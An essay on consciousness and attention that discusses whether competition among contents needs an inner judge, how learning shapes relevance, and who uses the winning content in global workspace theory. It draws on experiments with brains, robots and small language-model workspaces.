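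They take the theorem as a reason to use softmax, but it doesn't favour competition over ranking. The output of a ranking module that always forwards the top score switches abruptly at a tie, and so does the output of any contest that the top scorer always wins. The theorem also isn't very worrying, because picking the wrong content when two scores are almost equal does little harm if the scores reflect what the contents are worth.

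The model doesn't explain how the scores come to do that. Drousiotis and colleagues treat the values and costs as "fixed primitives" and leave it to future work to explain how a brain might infer or learn them. Critics said that competition only moves the judge into the scores, and in this model it could have moved into those values and costs. Somebody outside the model decided that the mathematics was worth 1.2 and the worry 1. Whether the worry's victory counts as a capture or as a sensible response to a real problem also depends on those two numbers.

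### Scores that come from experience

Most defenders of competition say that learning sets the scores. Shanahan (2006), in *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, gives the simple example of a simulated robot that stands among three coloured cylinders and can see only the one in front of it. Its strongest impulse is to turn right. A part modelled on the basal ganglia picks the action with the highest salience but holds it back until that salience passes a threshold.

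During the delay, the robot simulates the turn and predicts that it would see a red cylinder. Another part is modelled on the amygdala, a brain region that links stimuli with threat and reward. If this part has learned to associate red with punishment, it lowers the salience of turning right. Turning left now has the highest salience. The robot predicts that this would bring a blue cylinder into view, and if it associates blue with reward, the salience of turning left rises above the threshold and the robot turns left. One part only picked the largest number and another only stored associations, yet the robot seems to have thought ahead. Its success is mostly due to the rewards and punishments, which it didn't choose.

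Such signals could correct a contest between two voices at a party. Suppose a friend's voice scores 0 and a stranger's scores 1, so that softmax at a temperature of 1 gives the friend a 27% chance of winning the listener's attention. The listener follows the stranger, misses a question from her friend, and receives a punishment of −1. One common learning rule then lowers the stranger's score and raises the friend's, with larger changes when the choice was less likely. The stranger had a 73% chance, so both scores move by 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, and the friend's chance rises to 39%. If the listener had followed her friend and received a reward of +1, both scores would have moved by 0.73, and the friend's chance would have risen to 61%.

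The rule uses only what the listener chose, how likely that choice was, and how well it turned out, not what either person was saying. The gating model similarly learned from rewards what to store, and the processors in the Conscious Turing Machine correct their scores after each contest. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, also works by small corrections. It calculates whether slightly increasing the weight of each connection would raise or lower a measure of error, then adjusts all the weights to reduce that error.

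Learning could also reduce capture, but only if the feedback depends on what happens to the student after a module wins. In the model of Drousiotis and colleagues, a module benefits from winning whether or not this helps the student. If learning strengthened whatever had just won, the worry would become even easier to amplify.

### Whether the trainer is a judge

A person who trains a machine by labelling the right answers judges from outside the machine. A language model that learns to predict the next word doesn't need a labeller, because the right answer is the word that comes next in the text. But people wrote that text, and they wrote about what they considered relevant. Their judgement therefore reaches the model through its training data, although none of them assessed the model's choices.

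Part of a brain's trainer is inside the brain, since the brain's own cells produce the dopamine signal. That makes the homunculus objection, which is about inner parts, more serious. But this inner trainer need not be a homunculus. A circuit that responds to sugar can train an animal to attend to ripe fruit, even if the circuit itself can't find fruit or compare it with anything else in view.

Social rewards are harder to explain this way. A friend's annoyance can act as a punishment only if the listener recognises it, and reading a face takes skill. The listener might have learned that skill earlier, if annoyed faces were usually followed by a loss of company or comfort. Each stage of learning would then build on an earlier one, going back to a few simple outcomes that animals find rewarding or painful without learning to.

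Natural selection can explain why the right content tends to win even when no part knows what is right. Suppose an inherited variation makes animals slightly quicker to notice predators. If 1 animal in 1,000 has it and those animals leave 1% more offspring in each generation, it will spread to just over half the population in about 700 generations, ignoring chance, even though nothing compares the quick animals with the slow ones. *Adaptation, Teleology, and Selection by Consequences* argues that natural selection and reinforcement are both selection processes, and that such processes are neither mechanistic nor teleological, meaning directed at a purpose. The claim that they are not mechanistic is disputable, since every birth and death has ordinary physical causes, but the argument that competition needs no judge requires only that they are not teleological.

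Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that the appeal to learning still leaves out the most important step. Before a system can learn to solve a problem, something has to settle what counts as success and which features of the world to consider. In machines, a programmer does this, though only indirectly in unsupervised learning, where nobody labels the data. If the system tries to calculate the best set of features, that calculation needs its own set of features, and so on without end. They argue that living things have goals of their own because they have to keep themselves alive, and that no algorithm can fully capture how living things find what is relevant.

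Jaeger and colleagues are right that a machine's training goal usually comes from outside, which supports the point that the trainer isn't an inner part. Their regress argument is less convincing. It shows that no system could calculate every relevant feature from scratch, but an animal inherits eyes and ears that pick up some features and miss others, because animals with those senses left more descendants. They also compare the process to an evolving population in which strategies compete. So they object to treating relevance as computation, but not to the idea that competition can produce it.

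Still, a general account of where good scores come from is not a full theory of relevance. According to *What active inference still can't do*, researchers generally accept that cognitive science does not fully explain how people focus on what matters even in situations that seem entirely new.

### The key and the locksmith

A locksmith cuts a key's teeth to fit a lock, and the key can then open the lock without the locksmith. Similarly, we would explain why the friend's voice won a moment ago by describing the incoming sounds, the strengths of the connections and the inhibition between neurons. To explain why those connections usually favour what matters, we would describe the listener's past and that of her ancestors. Critics who insist that some part of the present mechanism must know which voice matters have confused these two explanations. But a defender who describes only the inhibition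 hasn't explained why the voice that matters usually wins.

Appealing to learning can also be too easy, because a theorist could credit it with any good choice. Mistakes are a better test of whether learned competition or a judge made the choice. When circumstances change, a judge who understood what was relevant should adapt at once, whereas a competition shaped by learning should sometimes keep favouring what used to be rewarded.

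Language models make mistakes that look more like those of a trained contest. In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) traced the models' distraction by irrelevant passages in a long text to a small group of attention heads, units that each compute their own scores over the text. The models were distracted when these heads gave too little weight to the relevant passages. The researchers increased this weight by adjusting the heads' queries and keys, without specifying which passages were relevant, so the models presumably already had information about relevance that their scores didn't fully use. Similarly, the more useful content in the student's case was available but lost.

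New instructions, such as the host's request to listen for mentions of the mayor, are the hardest case for the appeal to learning, because the listener has not yet been rewarded for attending to the right things. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes a method that gives language models a similar task. It divides a long text into segments of roughly 2,000 tokens and prompts the model to declare which ones it will use. The model can survey the whole text, then name the segments it needs and reason with only those, while a separate program blocks its attention to the others. The models had no special training for this task. Training on a vast range of text has evidently given them a general ability to turn an instruction into a choice of what to attend to, which Hazy and colleagues' gates lacked.

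Researchers know in detail how such a model learned, because engineers wrote the training rule, but they can explain only parts of how it recognises that a segment matters. The V4 neurons are nearly the opposite case. Reynolds and colleagues could describe the contest in an equation but could not explain why the attended bar had an advantage. Researchers come closest to having both explanations for the gating network, though only for a few laboratory tasks.

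## Who uses the content that wins

Once the friend's voice has won, something in the listener's brain still has to work out what the friend meant, remember it and produce a reply. A theorist who leaves those jobs to an inner listener still has a homunculus in the model, even though competition has replaced the one that selected the voice.

### "And then what happens?"

Dennett calls "And then what happens?" the Hard Question, and he puts it to anyone who identifies consciousness with a particular kind of brain activity. A theorist who proposes that a content becomes conscious when it ignites still has to explain why igniting lets it influence speech, memory and action. Dennett thinks that theorists who leave out this step encourage people to imagine a viewer who does the rest.

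He himself answers, as in his comparison with fame, that winning consists in having those effects. He tells the story of Jim, a first-time novelist who is about to appear on the cover of *Time* and on Oprah Winfrey's show. Then an earthquake destroys San Francisco, and for a month the world can think of nothing else. Jim has everything that normally makes a person famous, but he isn't famous, because the usual effects never follow. Similarly, a content that was strong enough to win but then affected nothing would not have been conscious.

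This answer requires more than availability. Jim's novel was in most bookshop windows, available to many people who never picked it up. Dehaene and Naccache had proposed that the global availability of information is what we experience as a conscious state. Dennett agrees that availability doesn't have to produce a further experience, but he adds that the content must actually exert its influence over time. A theorist who accepts this needs evidence that a content reaches other processes and that they use it.

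In a 1994 study that Dennett cites, Debner and Jacoby flashed a word and then asked people to complete its first few letters to make a different word. After "table", for example, "tab" could become "tablet". People who had noticed the flashed word could follow the instruction. When the word appeared too briefly for them to notice, they tended to give the flashed word instead. A content that loses the competition can therefore still influence what people do, but people could counteract that influence only when they had noticed the word.

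### An audience of unconscious specialists

The audience in Baars's theatre is a crowd of unconscious specialists, and each interprets the broadcast in its own way. Baars gives the example of the question "What is your mother's maiden name?" The question becomes conscious, and after a short pause the answer comes to mind without conscious work. It is as if a member of the audience had solved the problem and climbed onto the stage to announce the answer. Specialists in multiplication would presumably receive the same question and do nothing with it.

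In a 1959 comment on Selfridge's Pandemonium, quoted by Dennett, the computer scientist John McCarthy similarly suggested that the conscious part of thought might be what the demons shout for each other to hear. The demons are then one another's audience, so there is no need for a listener above them.

A crowd of specialists avoids the regress as Attneave recommended, by dividing the homunculus's work. *The Cartesian Theater* prefers the workspace to the image of a theatre because the theatre "delegates too much intelligence" to the observer in the audience. But the division helps only if each specialist's job is narrow enough to explain, since a specialist that understood whatever the friend says would still be the inner listener.

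However, Baars also writes that an "observing self" seems to be a necessary framework for conscious experience. His evidence comes partly from split-brain patients, whose hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. In these patients, a "narrative interpreter" in the left frontal cortex takes in conscious information, comments on it and acts on it. If this interpreter only turns broadcasts into descriptions, it is another specialist, though with a large role. But if nothing becomes conscious until the interpreter receives it, the interpreter has a privileged place in the audience and is Dennett's official viewer.

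Baars leans towards giving an observing self a privileged role when he discusses patients whose usual self disappears for weeks or months. These patients report losing time, as if they had not been conscious. But they might have been conscious and failed to remember it, so their reports don't show that experience requires an observing self.

### Whether being available is the same as being seen

Suppose every specialist receives the friend's words and none of them is a disguised listener. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks this account would still leave out conscious experience. *Global Access, Embodiment, and the Conscious Subject* (Shanahan, 2005) quotes his question, "Why should global accessibility give rise to conscious experience?" Unlike the homunculus objection, which is that a theory relies on a hidden viewer, Chalmers's objection applies even to a theory without one.

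According to Dennett, a theory that makes the brain sound like an automated factory seems to have missed the subject altogether, but a theory that still needs a witness has only postponed the explanation. He accepts the first kind of theory. In his account, the specialists do all the work that the witness would have done after watching the show, so the person is already present in the effects of the winning content. He compares those who want something more to naive Americans who believe that a dollar has real value beyond what it will buy.

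The comparison between experience and the intrinsic value of a dollar works if our only reason to believe in experience is what it does. Chalmers would deny that this is our only reason, since a person with a headache seems to have a more direct reason to believe in the pain than anyone has to believe in a dollar's intrinsic value.

Shanahan tries to undermine Chalmers's question with an argument from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In Wittgenstein's example, someone writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain private sensation occurs. If nothing outside the sensation bears on whether it is the same one as before, nothing distinguishes a correct entry from one that only seems correct. Shanahan concludes that talk of an inner realm, separate from anything the brain or body does, assumes the division that Chalmers's argument is supposed to establish.

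He also denies that the workspace is a homunculus or an inner observer, and he points out that programmers have built workspaces into working software. But he thinks a subject also requires specialists that can use the same messages and that serve a common purpose. In an animal, a single body meets both conditions, because the senses all gather information from one place and the specialists all help to keep that body alive. The viewer is then the whole animal, not a part of its brain. This is a good answer to someone looking for the missing audience, but it won't satisfy anyone who rejects the diary argument, because Chalmers's question applies equally to a workspace with or without a body.

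Both sides have tried to settle the matter with an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling briefly showed people twelve numbers in three rows of four. When he asked for a single row after the numbers disappeared, people gave an average of 3.3 correct numbers out of four, whichever row he chose, so they must have retained about ten of the twelve in some form. When he asked for the whole grid, they gave only 4.5 correct numbers. The philosophers Tim Bayne and David Chalmers argue that people experience the whole grid but have access to only part of it.

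Shanahan replies that the workspace may at first broadcast the layout and a few details, while an unconscious visual store briefly holds the rest. Asking for a row brings some of its numbers into the workspace. The philosopher Ned Block has also argued that experience and access are distinct. Shanahan and Baars, in *Global Workspace Theory Emerges Unscathed*, answer that his challenge relies on an outdated idea of access and confuses the workspace with working memory. Both sides accept that people in Sperling's experiments retained more than they could report, but the results don't settle whether people experienced each number before anyone asked for it.

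### A model of attention

Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, give a different reason for thinking that winning is not enough. They start from biased competition. When a person attends to an apple, the brain's representation of the apple has suppressed its rivals, and the brain has detailed information about a red, round object. That information can support the report "the apple is red" but not the report "I am aware of the apple", because it contains nothing about the person or the person's relation to the apple.

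According to the theory, the brain gets the missing information from an "attention schema", a simplified model of its own attention, which it links to its model of the self and its representation of the apple. The schema would be useful because a controller usually does better with a model of what it controls. For example, the brain uses a simplified model of the body to guide the arm, and people whose arms are numb and hidden from view have trouble holding them still.

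The attention schema would leave out inhibition and competing signals, because the brain has no practical use for those details. When a person attends to an apple, the schema would depict something that takes mental possession of the apple by no physical means. A brain that relied on this schema would conclude that it had a non-physical awareness. If the theory is right, it also helps to explain why the homunculus is so tempting, since the schema depicts something inside us that takes possession of objects but omits the mechanism of attention.

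The processes that control attention and speech could use the schema directly, just as those that move the arm use the model of the body, so nobody inside the brain would have to read it and draw the conclusion. The theory also predicts that people should be able to attend to things without awareness, but with poorer control. Graziano and Webb review many studies in which attention and awareness did not occur together, and at least some of them found this loss of control.

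As a reply to Chalmers, the theory changes what needs explaining. Graziano and Webb hold that a theory has to explain only why the brain concludes that it has subjective experience, while Chalmers thinks there is also an experience to explain. The theory also doesn't depend on how the apple won the competition. A brain that selected the apple with a ranking module would need the same schema to report being aware of the apple.

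### Testing whether anything uses the broadcast

Experimenters can't yet test directly whether availability amounts to experience, but they can test whether a process uses what it receives. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, argue that the usual evidence fails to show this. They imagine a network with two memories, one for who holds each object and one for where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", one part of the network could send the name "Jeff" to another, which then looks up where Jeff is. Or the first part could work out the whole answer, and the second only pass it on. In both cases the network answers correctly, and fails if the researchers cut the connection.

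Their test replaces the sender's message with one recorded while the network was processing a different set of facts. In the original facts, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other set, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The answer then reveals what the receiver did with the new message:

| What the receiver does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores the new message | Room |
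| Relays the answer from the other set of facts | Kitchen |
| Combines "Bill has it" with its own memory of where Bill is | Hospital |

He and Wu first tried this on four small networks, each designed so that it could only relay or only recombine. The test identified the correct operation in all 4,096 cases.

They then applied it to AFGW (short for Access-First Global Workspace), a small language model built for the purpose. It has four modules. One reads only the records of who holds what, another reads only the records of where people are, and the other two have no memory. The modules go through four rounds for each token of the answer. In each round, every module writes a message, and softmax assigns weights to these messages and to an empty message. The weighted mixture goes to every module before the next round. The designers fixed which module answers each kind of question, but they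 trained the model only on final answers, so training determined what the messages contained.

Four trained versions of AFGW correctly answered 98% of the questions that needed both memories, but only 21% to 27% when He and Wu cut the broadcast. When He and Wu swapped a single message, the versions gave the recombined answer, "hospital" in the example, in 97.2% of 2,048 cases and relayed the answer from the other set of facts in only 1.0%. Without the swap, they gave the recombined answer in 0.4% of cases.

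Further tests showed that the message determines which record the location module retrieves from its memory. The module finds a record using a query, which is a list of numbers. When the researchers left the swapped message in place but restored the module's original query, the original output returned in 2,047 of the 2,048 cases. When they kept the original message and changed only the query to the altered one, the output matched that of the full swap, again in 2,047 cases.

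This receiver is about as unlike an inner viewer as a member of Baars's audience could be, because it matches a query to a record without understanding footballs or hospitals. At least some use of a broadcast therefore needs no homunculus, though following a friend's story at a party takes far more than looking up a record.

Baars's audience has many members, so He and Wu also trained a variant in which one sender serves three receivers. The receivers store people's locations, colours and access rights. After a single message was swapped, all three receivers gave their own recombined answers in 84% of 1,024 cases, compared with 3% without the swap. This is a good small example of Baars's idea that a message goes to everyone and each specialist interprets it in its own way.

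### Use without a contest, and a contest without use

The most important result for theories of competition came when He and Wu removed the learned contest. They trained matching models in which each of the four modules and the empty message always had a weight of one fifth, whatever the question. The numbers below are out of 2,048:

| | Learned weights | Equal fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with no swap | 2,006 | 2,001 |
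| Recombined answers after swapping one message | 1,990 | 1,835 |
| Recombined answers after swapping three messages | 2,001 | 2,001 |

The contest did affect how the content travelled. In four similar models with less training, the learned weights gave the sender's message more than 95% of the mixture, on average, in the round that mattered most. Equal weights gave it only a fifth, so swapping one message changed fewer answers. But when the researchers swapped the sender's messages in all three rounds that the receiver could use, models with equal weights gave as many recombined answers as models with learned weights. The receivers in the equal-weight models had therefore learned to use the broadcast even though no messages had competed to enter it.

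But the modules in a workspace model may hardly need what the workspace sends them. He and Wu built another workspace model with four modules, a contest and a broadcast, and let one module read all the records. Two trained versions answered every test question correctly. When the researchers cut the broadcast to the modules, none of 2,048 answers changed. When they also cut a separate signal that carried the goal, 2,017 were still correct. The module that read all the records could look up the holder and then the place by itself. The workspace still had some use, because the part that produced the answer also read it directly, and cutting that link made 405 answers wrong.

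Competition between contents and use of the winner therefore need separate evidence. The sudden, all-or-none brain responses to faint sounds, for example, may show how a content wins without showing what happens to it afterwards. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" inside Claude changed the model's later answers, which is good evidence that the model uses that content, but signs of competition are still missing there.

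Even a broadcast that the rest of the system depends on may not have the kind of audience Baars describes. He and Wu trained two models with the same architecture, in which the sender could read both memories. In one model, they scrambled the receiver's records during training, so only the sender could work out the answer. When tested with intact records, that model's receiver still relayed the sender's answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other model's receiver combined the broadcast with its own records in all 512. Both models answered nearly every question correctly, and both failed without the broadcast. Training determined what the receiver did, so a diagram of the architecture would not answer Dennett's question.

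AFGW has only 6.9 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and its designers split the facts between two memories so that the modules would have to communicate. Models in which one module could read both memories still recombined in 97% of cases, so the split is only part of the explanation. A more serious limit is that equal weights are practical only in a small workspace. AFGW has four modules, and two of them have no facts to send. In the Conscious Turing Machine, an equal mixture would give each processor less than one part in 16 million of the broadcast. A large workspace probably needs some kind of selection, but a ranking module could provide it as well as a contest could.

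Some evidence of use comes from larger models that nobody designed around a workspace. He and Wu tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open language model about 200 times the size of AFGW, on a task where it produced a name and later looked up that name's code in a table. Swapping the internal representation of the name raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, studied models that process pictures as well as text. Changing a concept inside these models could redirect their answers to questions that took several steps of reasoning, so the models were using the concept, not merely displaying it. In a model they trained themselves, concepts became readable early in training, but the model learned only later to reliably make available the concepts that a question called for. Readable concepts and the ability to select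 among them can therefore develop at different times. Huang and Wang don't claim that these models have experiences.

### Measuring what passes through a workspace

Kanai (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, offers a mathematical way to look for a workspace in any network. It defines a workspace by mediation, meaning that a group of units takes in activity from the rest of the network, transforms it and sends effects back. One matrix, *R*, describes how past activity elsewhere drives the group's internal state. Another, *O*, describes how that state affects the rest of the network later. Their product

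*H* = *OR*

describes what passes through the group.

Suppose a group has two units with no connection between them. The rest of the network drives only the first unit, and only the second affects the rest of the network. The group receives and sends signals, but what it receives never affects what it sends, so *H* is zero. Tests that measured input and output separately would miss this.

Kanai uses *H* and the matrices behind it to measure four things:

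- how much the group could pass on if its inputs and outputs matched perfectly
- how well they do match
- how many distinct signals it can carry
- how widely it connects different parts of the network

In a simulated network of 64 units, Kanai planted a group of four that mediated between the others. A combination of the four measures ranked this group first among all 635,376 possible groups of four. A decoy group, made of two units that mostly received signals and two that mostly sent them, had three-quarters of the planted group's potential. It realised 14.5% of its own potential, while the planted group realised 98%.

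None of the four measures describes how contents compete. A group could score highly on all of them whether a contest, a ranking module or nothing had selected what passed through it. The measures could help researchers find a workspace in a brain, but they would need other tests to find out how contents get in.

Kanai has also made a preliminary attempt to apply them to electrical recordings from the brains of four macaques. Under deep anaesthesia, roughly twice as much activity passed through the candidate groups, but their inputs and outputs matched about 9% less well. Strong activity in a candidate workspace is therefore poor evidence that the rest of the brain is using it well.
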